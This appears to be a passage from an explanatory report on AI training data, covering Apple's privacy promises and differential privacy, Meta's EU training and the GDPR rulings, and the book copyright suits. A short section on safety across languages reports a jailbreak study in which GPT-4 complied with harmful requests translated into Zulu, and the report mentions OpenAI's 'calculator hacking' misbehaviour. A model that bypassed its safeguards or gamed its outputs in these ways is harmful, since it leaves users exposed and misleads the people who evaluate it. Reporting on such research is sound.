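Apple avoids most disputes over stored chats by promising not to train on them. The latest version of this policy is in its June 2026 description of its newest foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its Apple Intelligence features. Apple says it does not train these models on "our users' private personal data or user interactions". It uses public information, data it has licensed or bought, open-source data, data from dedicated studies and synthetic data.

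Apple made the same promise in 2025, when it described the data it paid for as licensed from publishers. By January 2026, it was using the broader phrase "licensed or purchased from third parties" (Apple, 2026), which could also cover printed books that it buys and scans.

The promise still rests on Apple's word. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that, according to Apple, outside researchers can verify that Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models, never stores user data. That check would not show what is in the training data. Apple did repeat the promise in a court filing in March 2026, where a false statement would have more serious consequences for the company than in a product announcement.

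The policy covers only training, not testing, and only Apple's own users. It still lets Apple collect statistics on how people use Apple Intelligence if they opt in to a setting called Device Analytics.

### How websites opt out

Apple's crawler, Applebot, collects pages for both search and training. A publisher can allow crawling but refuse training by disallowing Applebot-Extended in its robots.txt file, much as it can with Google-Extended. Apple can still show the publisher's site in Siri and Spotlight, Apple's search tool. The publisher has to add a separate tag to its pages to keep their text out of the AI-written answers that Siri and Search give to general questions.

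Apple says Applebot does not crawl pages behind logins or paywalls. People can object to Applebot crawling pages that contain their personal data, such as a blog, but Apple may reject the objection.

Applebot began crawling around 2015 and Apple has collected text for training since 2018, but until about June 2024 publishers could refuse training only by blocking Applebot entirely. Apple announced Apple Intelligence that same month, and it trained the first models before publishing a paper about them on 29 July. Most publishers therefore probably could not keep their pages out of those models unless they had already blocked Applebot.

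### How Apple learns from emails it does not read

A company that never sees its users' messages may write training examples that look nothing like them. In April 2025 Apple described a way to reduce this problem for features such as email summaries:

1. A language model writes a large set of artificial emails on many topics. One of Apple's examples is an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
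2. Apple converts each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to Device Analytics.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.
4. The device sends Apple a signal about its choice, with random noise added so that Apple cannot tell what that device really chose.
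5. Apple adds up the signals to find the most popular artificial emails. It can use these for training or testing, or write variations (such as soccer instead of tennis) and start another round.

The real emails never leave the device, but they still influence the training data because they determine which artificial emails Apple keeps. This is consistent with the policy if "private personal data" means the messages themselves, though some users may read the promise more broadly.

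Apple uses a similar method for Genmoji, which are emoji that a model draws from a written description. It polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and some of the answers are random. Apple makes enough of the answers random that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

Both methods have limitations. A device can choose only among the emails Apple has sent it, so it picks the nearest one even if none resembles its user's real messages. People who share analytics may also write different emails from people who don't. In its description, Apple doesn't report how much the method improved its summaries.

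### What differential privacy guarantees

The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a result. A randomized procedure M has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = y]

for every possible output y and every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ in one person's data. In Apple's case, each device adds its own noise before it reports, a variant called local differential privacy. Here x and x′ can be any two true answers from one device, and y is what the device sends. A small ε means that the device would send almost the same reports whatever the truth was. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes an earlier system of this kind that covered hundreds of millions of users.

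Suppose Apple asks devices a yes-or-no question, and each device answers truthfully with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A device whose true answer is yes reports yes with probability 0.75, and one whose true answer is no reports yes with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Apple's real system is more complicated, and its 2025 description does not give ε.

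If a share s of devices would truthfully answer yes, the share that reports yes is

0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s

If 30% of devices report yes, then s = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10, so Apple can estimate that the true share is 10%. It learns much less about any one person. Before seeing a device's report, Apple would put the chance of a true yes at 10%. A yes report raises that to only 25%, because most yes reports are false.

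### Why rare failures are lost in the noise

If Apple used the same method to count a harmful reply that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, with each device checking one conversation, nearly all the yes reports would be noise. About 25,000 of every 100,000 devices would report yes even if no harmful reply had occurred, and the one real case would raise that number by half a report on average.

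With n reports, of which a share q say yes, the standard error of the estimate is

2 · √(q(1 − q) / n)

For a rare failure, q is close to 0.25, so the standard error is about 0.866/√n. To reduce it to half the true rate, or 0.000005, √n must be about 173,000, which means about 30 billion reports, nearly four for every person on Earth. The table shows how many reports are needed for the same relative precision at other rates.

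| True rate | Noisy reports needed | Conversations needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 336 | 36 |
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 billion | 400,000 |

When a failure becomes ten times rarer, a company that reads conversations needs about ten times as many conversations to detect it, while a company that relies on noisy reports needs about a hundred times as many reports.

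Adding less noise reduces the number of reports needed. If devices sent the true answer 99% of the time, about 410 million reports would be enough, but the ratio would rise from 3 to 99 and each report would reveal far more about its sender. Asking the same people repeatedly also weakens the guarantee, because the ratios multiply. Ten reports from one person allow a ratio of up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

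Some safety failures are common enough to count this way. Counting "calculator hacking", which OpenAI found in 352 of every million GPT-5.4 replies, would take about 24 million reports in the illustrative system. But the company would already have to know which failure to ask devices about. OpenAI discovered calculator hacking by searching through whole replies, whereas Apple designed its method so that it cannot see unusual ones. The device would also need software that can recognize a harmful reply. Such counts are therefore much better suited to learning what people commonly write about than to finding rare safety failures.

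Apple has to look for failures in its models without using users' private data. Its June 2026 account describes human testers, including native speakers of the languages it supports, who try to provoke bad behavior. It also describes separate models that act as safeguards in each language. The account reports "significant progress" on safety but gives no failure rates.

### Whether the policy made Apple's models worse

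Apple's policy of training its models without users' private data may not be the reason for its delays in AI. In June 2024 the company promised a more personal Siri that could use information from people's messages and act inside their apps. It postponed those features in March 2025 and didn't present an entirely new Siri until June 2026, after agreeing to build its models with Google's help.

The policy may have contributed to Siri's delay, because Apple excludes records of people asking an assistant to do things and then correcting it, and such records are hard to find on the public web. But Apple executives attributed the delay to the design of Siri's first version, which they said did not work reliably enough.

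Apple's latest comparisons test its new models only against its old ones, so they do not show how much better the new models would have been if trained on users' conversations, or how they compare with ChatGPT. Apple reports that its own graders preferred the answers of its main new server model on 64.7% of text prompts and those of the 2025 model on 8.7%. For the small model that runs on phones, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. Apple made these gains without changing its promise about user data, so the policy did not prevent rapid improvement. Apple promised benchmarks in a technical report that summer, but none appears to have come out by early December.

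The 2025 results are more informative because *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) compares Apple's models with similar ones from other companies. Apple reported that its server model compared favorably with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is of similar size, but trailed larger models such as GPT-4o. King and colleagues had concluded that both Meta and OpenAI appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. If Scout learned from such chats, they did not give it a clear lead over Apple's model. GPT-4o's lead may come from OpenAI's user data, but it could just as easily come from the model's size.

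Apple wants many features to run on the phone itself, which limits the size of the models it can use for them. Its basic on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Its most powerful on-device model has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Training on customers' private messages would not remove these limits.

Staffing and strategy are other possible explanations. The head of Apple's foundation model team left for Meta in July 2025, and Apple had designed its AI around its own devices and chips while its rivals were building ever larger models for data centers.

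Apple could keep the policy and still measure some of the capability its models lose because of it. It already collects data through studies, so it could ask volunteers to donate their Siri requests, then post-train two copies of the same model identically, except that only one would train on the donated requests. Graders who don't know which copy is which could compare the two. This would cost far less than pretraining two models, but it would not show what hundreds of millions of conversations might add.

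### What Apple gets from Google

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple presented the five resulting models in June. It calls them "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and the most capable one runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

Apple's statement that the models contain "none" of Google's Gemini assistant can be consistent with the agreement, because a company can use another company's model for training without running it in its own product. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple trained the models on proprietary data and refined them using Gemini's outputs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* likewise describes them as distilled from unspecified Gemini models, meaning that they learned partly by imitating those models' answers.

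This complicates Apple's promise, because Google trained Gemini 3 Pro partly on its users' data, including their chats. If Apple learned from that model or a similar one, Google users' conversations may have helped shape Apple's models. Apple would still be keeping its word, since its promise covers only training on the data of "our users". But it would get some of the benefit of user data while Google collected it and took the legal and reputational risk.

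The agreement is also weak evidence about what Apple lacked. Google had user data, but it also had larger models, more computing power and more experience building both. Apple could have been short of any of these.

### The lawsuits over books

Apple's policy should protect it from some of OpenAI's legal problems, since users can't easily sue over private data that Apple didn't train on. But the people who wrote the rest of the training data could still sue.

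Authors Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple on 5 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) reports that they accused it of training Apple Intelligence on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Two neuroscientists, Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, sued in October. They also alleged that Apple had used copies of e-books sold in its book app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* (2025). The court combined these cases with a third in November, and the plaintiffs want to represent a larger class of copyright owners.

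Apple is connected to Books3 through RedPajama, a public dataset. In its answer of 30 March 2026, Apple (2026) admitted that it had trained its OpenELM model on the part of RedPajama labeled "Books", and that RedPajama included a dataset sometimes called Books3. Apple said it did not know whether Books3 contained the plaintiffs' works.

The professors treat OpenELM as part of Apple Intelligence in their complaint, but Apple stresses that it is a separate, non-commercial research model. If Apple is right, the OpenELM evidence does not show that Apple used pirated books in its products. But Apple also admitted that the training data for some of its own foundation models contained books or parts of books. The source of those books matters more to the case, and Apple did not identify it in its answer.

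Apple's main defense is fair use, and it cites two 2025 rulings on training with books in cases against Anthropic and Meta. It also argues that the case can't proceed as a class action because questions such as who owns each copyright and whether Apple's use harmed sales need separate answers for each book.

The authors have since amended their complaint. The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026) reports that the new version accuses Apple of using copies of their books from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated books. It also says Apple started a program called Project Borders in 2025 to scan books for AI training. According to Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026), the complaint says Apple found it cheaper to buy and scan printed books than to license e-books. The court has agreed to keep some details of the project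 sealed. No ruling on fair use in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

There is little reason to think Apple turned to books because it had ruled out its users' messages. Companies that train on chats also want books, because a model learns different things from a long, edited book than from a short conversation.

Apple faces other claims over its training data. Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* covers a proposed class action by YouTube creators who accuse Apple of scraping millions of videos. Apple replies that they are suing under the wrong part of US copyright law. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Apple and five AI companies together, but a judge told them to bring separate cases, as Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over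 AI Copyright Infringement* describes a shareholder's suit accusing Apple's executives and directors of knowingly using copyrighted material despite the risk of lawsuits like these.

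## Meta's pause and restart of training on European posts

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, planned to train its models on Europeans' public posts, while Apple promised to keep its users' private data out of training. Regulators and privacy groups delayed Meta's plan by almost a year. Meta argued throughout that its models would serve Europeans badly without those posts.

### The 2024 plan and the pause

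In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its Llama language models on adults' public content. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form. It planned to start training on 26 June and, as with Anthropic's consumer chats, to include the content of anyone who did not object.

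The privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, complained to 11 national regulators, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) accused Meta of deliberately making it cumbersome to refuse. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) replied for Meta that users could reach the form for refusing in three clicks.

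On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, for a common opinion on AI models. The board adopted one in December, and Meta announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May.

The pause led Meta to change its plan. A statement by the DPC (2025) lists an easier-to-use form inside the apps, a longer notice period, filters on model output, and de-identification, which removes some identifying details from the training data. The DPC also told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

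A German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started on schedule four days later.

### What Meta excluded

In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta says it does not train its AI on private messages with friends and family, or on public data from the accounts of people in the EU under 18. Both exclusions have gaps, because one person's data often appears in another person's account.

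| Material | Used for training? | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's public posts, photos and comments | Yes | The account holder, by objecting or making them private |
| Conversations with Meta AI | Yes | The user, by objecting |
| Private messages between friends | Not unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI | Everyone in the chat, by not sharing them |
| Posts from a minor's account | No | |
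| A child's photo in a parent's public post | Yes | The parent |
| Public posts by a school or club | Yes | The institution, by making them private, but nobody can object |

A second German court, in Schleswig, found that children's data would inevitably enter the training set through adults' posts, according to PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*. Meta also relies on the age users give. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critique of the German rulings, points out that children can open adult accounts by lying about their age.

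### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. If a finished model counted as anonymous, people could not use the GDPR to demand that its developer delete their data from it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case separately.

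A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

A low average risk is therefore not enough to make a model anonymous. Suppose a model trained on the posts of 100 million people readily gives out the home addresses of 50 of them. The average risk is one in two million, but the model is not anonymous because the risk to those 50 people is high.

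Meta's Llama models would have difficulty passing this test because Meta released them for anyone to download. An output filter can stop a chatbot from repeating an address, but someone who has the model itself can run it without the filter. The board also warned that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

### How the Cologne court applied the three steps

Training on personal data needs a legal basis even if the finished model is anonymous. Meta relied on legitimate interest instead of consent, which meant it had to meet a three-step test. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

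The board's first step requires an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant is an example it gives. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, Meta wanted an assistant adapted to regional customs and was about to start training it. The court accepted this. Pesch objects that the judges never mentioned Llama, a general-purpose model with many uses besides an assistant.

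In the second step, the court considered whether a less intrusive method would work as well. Verbraucherzentrale NRW suggested using anonymized data, synthetic data or only people's conversations with Meta's AI. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative. It thought scraping the web would intrude more on privacy, because Meta's safeguards would not apply, and would supply less regional material. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the judges had no doubt that training required large amounts of data, which nobody could reliably anonymize completely.

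However, this was an urgent application, so Meta only had to show that its claims were more likely true than false. The court thought it at least probable that Meta depended on these posts to adapt its AI to each region, which is a much weaker finding than a measured improvement in a model.

The third step, weighing Meta's interests against those of its users, was the closest. The court held that users could reasonably have expected AI training only on material they posted from 26 June 2024, the date in Meta's first announcement. But Meta planned to train on everything they had shared publicly since opening their accounts. For an account opened in early 2010, that meant more than 14 years of posts from before that date and 11 months from after it.

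For the older posts, the court relied on users' ability to object or make their posts private. It considered six weeks' notice sufficient and accepted Meta's evidence that the objection form worked, apart from ordinary errors. It also reasoned that the posts were already public, and that the model would probably not reproduce a detail unchanged if it appeared only once in a huge dataset. If someone objected after training had begun, their data could not be fully removed, but Meta told the court that it would leave such data out of future training, so the model would gradually retain less of it.

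These arguments are weakest for people who appear in someone else's posts. They cannot object, may not know about the post, and may not have a Facebook account. The court acknowledged this but considered the intrusion fairly minor.

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion or politics, and legitimate interest alone does not permit its use. The court accepted that the training data would contain some. It applied an exception to what users revealed about themselves in public posts. For what they revealed about others, it drew on a 2019 European ruling on search engines and held that the prohibition applies only once the affected person asks for removal. But Pesch writes that Meta had no procedure for people to object to data about them in other people's accounts, which would mean that the protection depended on a request people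 had no proper way to make.

The judges did not apply the rule literally because they thought doing so would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in Europe, and that the EU's lawmakers could not have wanted this when they passed the AI Act. They left open whether the European Court of Justice should decide the question if the case went to a full trial.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW also argued that Meta would break the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that this rule covers linking a person's Facebook data to their Instagram data, but not putting unlinked posts from both services into one training set. Pesch reports that the judges had called the plan a clear violation at the hearing. Her account relies on two people who were there, one of them on the plaintiff's side,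 and judges may change their minds after a hearing.

### What could follow if the training was unlawful

The EDPB's opinion set out general criteria and left individual cases to national regulators. It did not approve Meta's plan, although Meta wrote in April 2025 that the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". After the opinion, the DPC recommended further changes to Meta's updated proposal, which suggests that the original was not sufficient.

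If a regulator finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the company, restrict its use of the data for a time, or order it to delete part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, it can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The board described three situations:

1. The model still contains personal data and its developer goes on using it. The original violation then counts against the developer when it claims a legitimate interest in running the model.
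2. Another company uses such a model. That company must have made an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, particularly if a court or regulator has already found a violation.
3. The developer makes the model truly anonymous. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model itself, so the original violation should not affect its later use. Regulators can still punish the training.

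The second situation matters for Llama because many other businesses have downloaded it. Meta cannot recall those copies, so an order for Meta to delete the model would remove only its own copies.

In May 2025 noyb warned that if European data had been mixed with other data, Meta would have to delete the entire model. The board's opinion allows regulators to order deletion, but they must first weigh the harm against alternatives such as retraining. noyb also calculated that damages of €500 for each of about 400 million European users would come to €200 billion. The estimate assumes that every user would win the same payment. In Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025), a Meta spokesperson called noyb's arguments "wrong on the facts and the law".

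### Later decisions and proposed changes

The Hamburg privacy regulator, which oversees Meta's German office, had told the Cologne court that it would take its own action against Meta. According to Pesch, the regulator dropped that plan after the ruling because it wanted a consistent European position.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked the court in Schleswig to stop the training. The court rejected the request on 12 August 2025 because it was not urgent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*. SOMI had known of the plan since April but did not apply until 27 June. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025) reports SOMI's view that the ruling still showed Meta had broken the law. The court did not decide that question for either side, because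 it dismissed the request as too late.

Neither German court held a full trial. The Cologne ruling was one regional court's quick assessment, so it does not prove that training on social media posts is legal in Europe, although the DPC's decision not to block the training also suggests that it is.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would still have to weigh people's rights, and people would get an unconditional right to object. Companies could also leave some sensitive data in training sets if removing it took disproportionate effort. The proposal would write into law much of what the Cologne court had to infer, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it.

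Meta has since changed its terms again. Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (October 2026) reported that under the new terms people in the EU and UK could, for now, object to certain uses of their data for AI. A few days later, Norway's privacy regulator said people could opt out but that it was almost impossible to be certain, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

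### Whether Meta could have asked for consent

noyb argued that Meta legally needed users' consent and could easily have asked for it. It estimated that Meta could learn European languages if only 10% of its users agreed. With 400 million users, that would be 40 million people. noyb added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without access to social media data.

The comparison with OpenAI and Mistral is good evidence that a company can build a strong model without Facebook posts. It is weaker evidence that such a model will understand regional language, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still misunderstand a joke in Bavarian dialect. OpenAI also trains on many of its own users' chats, so its success doesn't show that a company can do without user data.

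The 10% estimate is more plausible for large languages than for small ones. If each user has written 5,000 words in public, a language with 30 million users would supply 150 billion words, and 10% of those users would still supply 15 billion. For a language with 300,000 users, the supply would fall from 1.5 billion words to 150 million. Meta would probably notice the loss much more with the smaller language, though it could fill some of the gap with books, newspapers and public records.

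People who agree to let Meta train on their posts may also differ from people who don't. Suppose 10% of a country's users write in dialect and are more wary of Meta than other users. Under opt-out, 20% of them object, compared with 10% of other users, so dialect writers make up 9.0% of those who remain. Under opt-in, 5% of them agree, compared with 10% of other users, so they make up 5.3% of those who agree. Opt-in distorts the sample more in this example, but Meta could largely correct for this by giving dialect posts more weight, because it can recognize dialect from the text.

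So consent would probably have reduced the benefit without eliminating it. Meta could have tested this by asking users in one country for consent and measuring how many agreed. The result would also have helped to establish, under the necessity step, whether Meta needed everyone else's posts.

### Whether European posts make a model more European

Meta argues that it needs Europeans' public content to make its models representative. Fratta wrote that without it, the models would not accurately understand "important regional languages, cultures or trending topics on social media". When Meta paused the plan, it said that without local information it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience" and therefore could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe. The 2025 announcement added dialects, local knowledge, humor and sarcasm to the things the models needed this content to understand.

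The general idea is reasonable, because a model that has seen little Slovenian slang will probably understand it less well, and public posts contain informal language that is scarce in newspapers and laws. But Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it started training on European posts, so its earlier statement that it could not launch without them was wrong, or at least stopped being true. Neither announcement gave test results to show whether the first version was second-rate.

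Public posts also don't fully represent what Europeans ask an AI assistant, since people post holiday photos and opinions about football but ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form. Conversations with Meta AI would match those requests better. The Cologne court did not rule on Meta's use of these conversations because Verbraucherzentrale NRW limited its case to public posts.

Posts also don't have to come from every user. A model trained on European posts should be compared with one trained on the best other European text available, rather than one trained without any. Developers can find such text. The makers of Apertus, a Swiss model, trained it on permitted text in many languages.

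### How safety varies by language

A model can also behave less safely in some languages than in others. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests and found that GPT-4 complied with 53% of them in Zulu but fewer than 1% in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures don't establish how large the gap is in current models.

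A more recent test suggests that differences remain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which government AI institutes and their partners tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The automated graders also varied in how reliably they matched human reviewers, so a company that relies on one may misjudge which languages are less safe.

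The exercise does not support Meta's case for using posts, because it compared languages rather than sources of training data, and the only official EU languages it included were English and French. A model may fail in Telugu because its training data included too little Telugu, because its safety training was mostly in English, or because the test prompt was badly translated. Only the first would be a reason to collect more local text, which would not have to come from social media.

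There is better evidence that safety training can carry over between languages. *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) describes training several multilingual models to prefer harmless text to toxic text, using only English examples and no local user posts. In one, mGPT, the share of toxic continuations across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. However, mGPT is a small model, and avoiding abusive language is easier than recognizing a disguised request for help with a crime.

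Posts might help a model recognize threats or street names for drugs in a local dialect. But they rarely show how an assistant should respond, and many contain the kind of abuse that safety training is meant to keep out of a model's responses. Translated safety examples do show how to respond, though they may miss local expressions.

Meta could test which kind of training data matters by making four copies of one model. It would leave the first unchanged and train the second on licensed local text, the third on the same amount of text from public posts, and the fourth on translated safety examples. Native speakers would then write ordinary and harmful requests in several European languages and grade the replies without knowing which copy had produced them. If the third copy understood dialect much better than the second, Meta would have evidence for its claim about culture. Meta could justify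 using the posts on safety grounds only if the third copy also refused more of the harmful requests than both the second and the fourth.

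## The lawsuits over books used by Anthropic and Meta

In the United States, authors sued Meta and Anthropic for copying their books without permission. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the cases within two days of each other in June 2025. Both held that the training in their case was fair use, but Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained some of the books.

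### The four fair use factors

A US court weighs four factors when it decides whether copying was fair:

1. **Purpose.** It helps the copier if the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. A commercial purpose counts against the copier.
2. **Nature of the work.** Fiction gets stronger protection than factual writing.
3. **Amount copied.** The court compares this with what the purpose reasonably required.
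4. **Market effect.** The court asks whether the copying reduces the market for the original, or its value.

No formula combines the fair use factors, so two judges can agree on most of them and still reach different results. Fair use is a defense, so the company has the burden of proof. If it loses, it can often continue as before by paying for a license.

### How Anthropic got its books

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company collected its books.

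Anthropic's first books were copies it knew were pirated. In early 2021 its cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. The company took at least five million more copies from the shadow library LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

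Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" with as little tedious work as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, because another large technology company soon made a deal with a major publisher.

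Turvey's team instead bought millions of printed books, often secondhand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

### Why training was fair but the pirated library was not

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, which was training. Alsup disagreed and judged three acts separately.

| Factor | Training on books | Scanning purchased books | Keeping a pirated library |
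|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favors Anthropic | Favors Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favors Anthropic | Favors Anthropic | Against |
| Market effect | Favors Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared training the model to a person reading many books and then writing something new. He thought it would be unthinkable to charge readers each time they drew on a book they remembered. He also assumed, as the plaintiffs claimed, that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. This didn't change the result, because software filtered Claude's output before it reached users, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any copy had reached the public. Alsup said the case would be different if infringing text had reached users.

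Alsup approved the scanning for a narrower reason. Each digital file replaced one paper book that Anthropic had bought, saved space and made the text searchable. There was no evidence that any file had left the company. The authors might have charged more for digital copies, but Alsup held that copyright law did not entitle them to that extra money. They earned nothing when Anthropic bought used copies.

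The pirated library was different because Anthropic had kept the copies for any use that might come up, including copies of books it had decided never to train on. Each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. Alsup doubted that a company could justify downloading a pirated book even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it, but he didn't need to decide that.

Therefore, if two companies trained identical models on the same novel, one using a purchased copy and the other a pirated copy, only the second would owe the novel's author damages. To defend itself, a company needs records of where it got each copy and how it used it. Anthropic had resisted showing which copies it used for training, and Alsup treated the gaps in the evidence as a point against the company.

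### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, and Anthropic settled in August 2025. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that his successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, so the average before legal fees is

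$1,500,000,000 / 482,000 ≈ $3,112 per book

Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, or roughly 439,000.

The settlement covers far fewer books than the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded. Many of those copies were duplicates, including five of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The settlement also left out books without a timely US copyright registration.

A trial could have cost Anthropic much more. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of the owner's loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

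| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,112, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum possible award and 2% of the maximum. A jury probably would not have awarded the maximum for every book, but Anthropic would have had difficulty denying willfulness because it had known the copies were pirated. The judge rejected some class members' objection that the settlement was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

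The agreement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, except any it must legally preserve. It does not require Anthropic to delete the models it trained on those files.

Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* describes the settlement as resolving only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works, without licensing future training. To train another model on one of these books, Anthropic needs a lawful copy and must either rely on fair use again or get the owner's permission. The authors can still sue if Claude gives users copies of their text.

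### Why Meta won

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their works. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025 in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*.

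Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. But he considered market harm the most important factor and thought the authors had argued it badly.

The authors who sued Meta said that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract their text and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The authors also said they had lost the chance to sell licenses for AI training. Chhabria held, as Alsup had, that the law did not entitle them to that market, because otherwise a copyright owner could claim market harm from almost any unlicensed use by citing the unpaid license fee.

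Chhabria thought the authors could have won by arguing that Llama would flood the market with competing books. They barely made that argument, and Barry Sookman (2025) quotes the judge's conclusion that they presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all".

The ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria expressly declined to hold that Meta's training was lawful in general. He expected companies to need permission in most cases.

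He also treated piracy differently than Alsup did. In his view, calling a download piracy did not settle whether it was fair use, because fair use analysis is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. Meta's use of shadow libraries could be relevant, but it did not automatically defeat the company's defense. Both companies had downloaded LibGen, so the judges' different approaches leave the law on pirated training data less settled than Anthropic's large payment might suggest.

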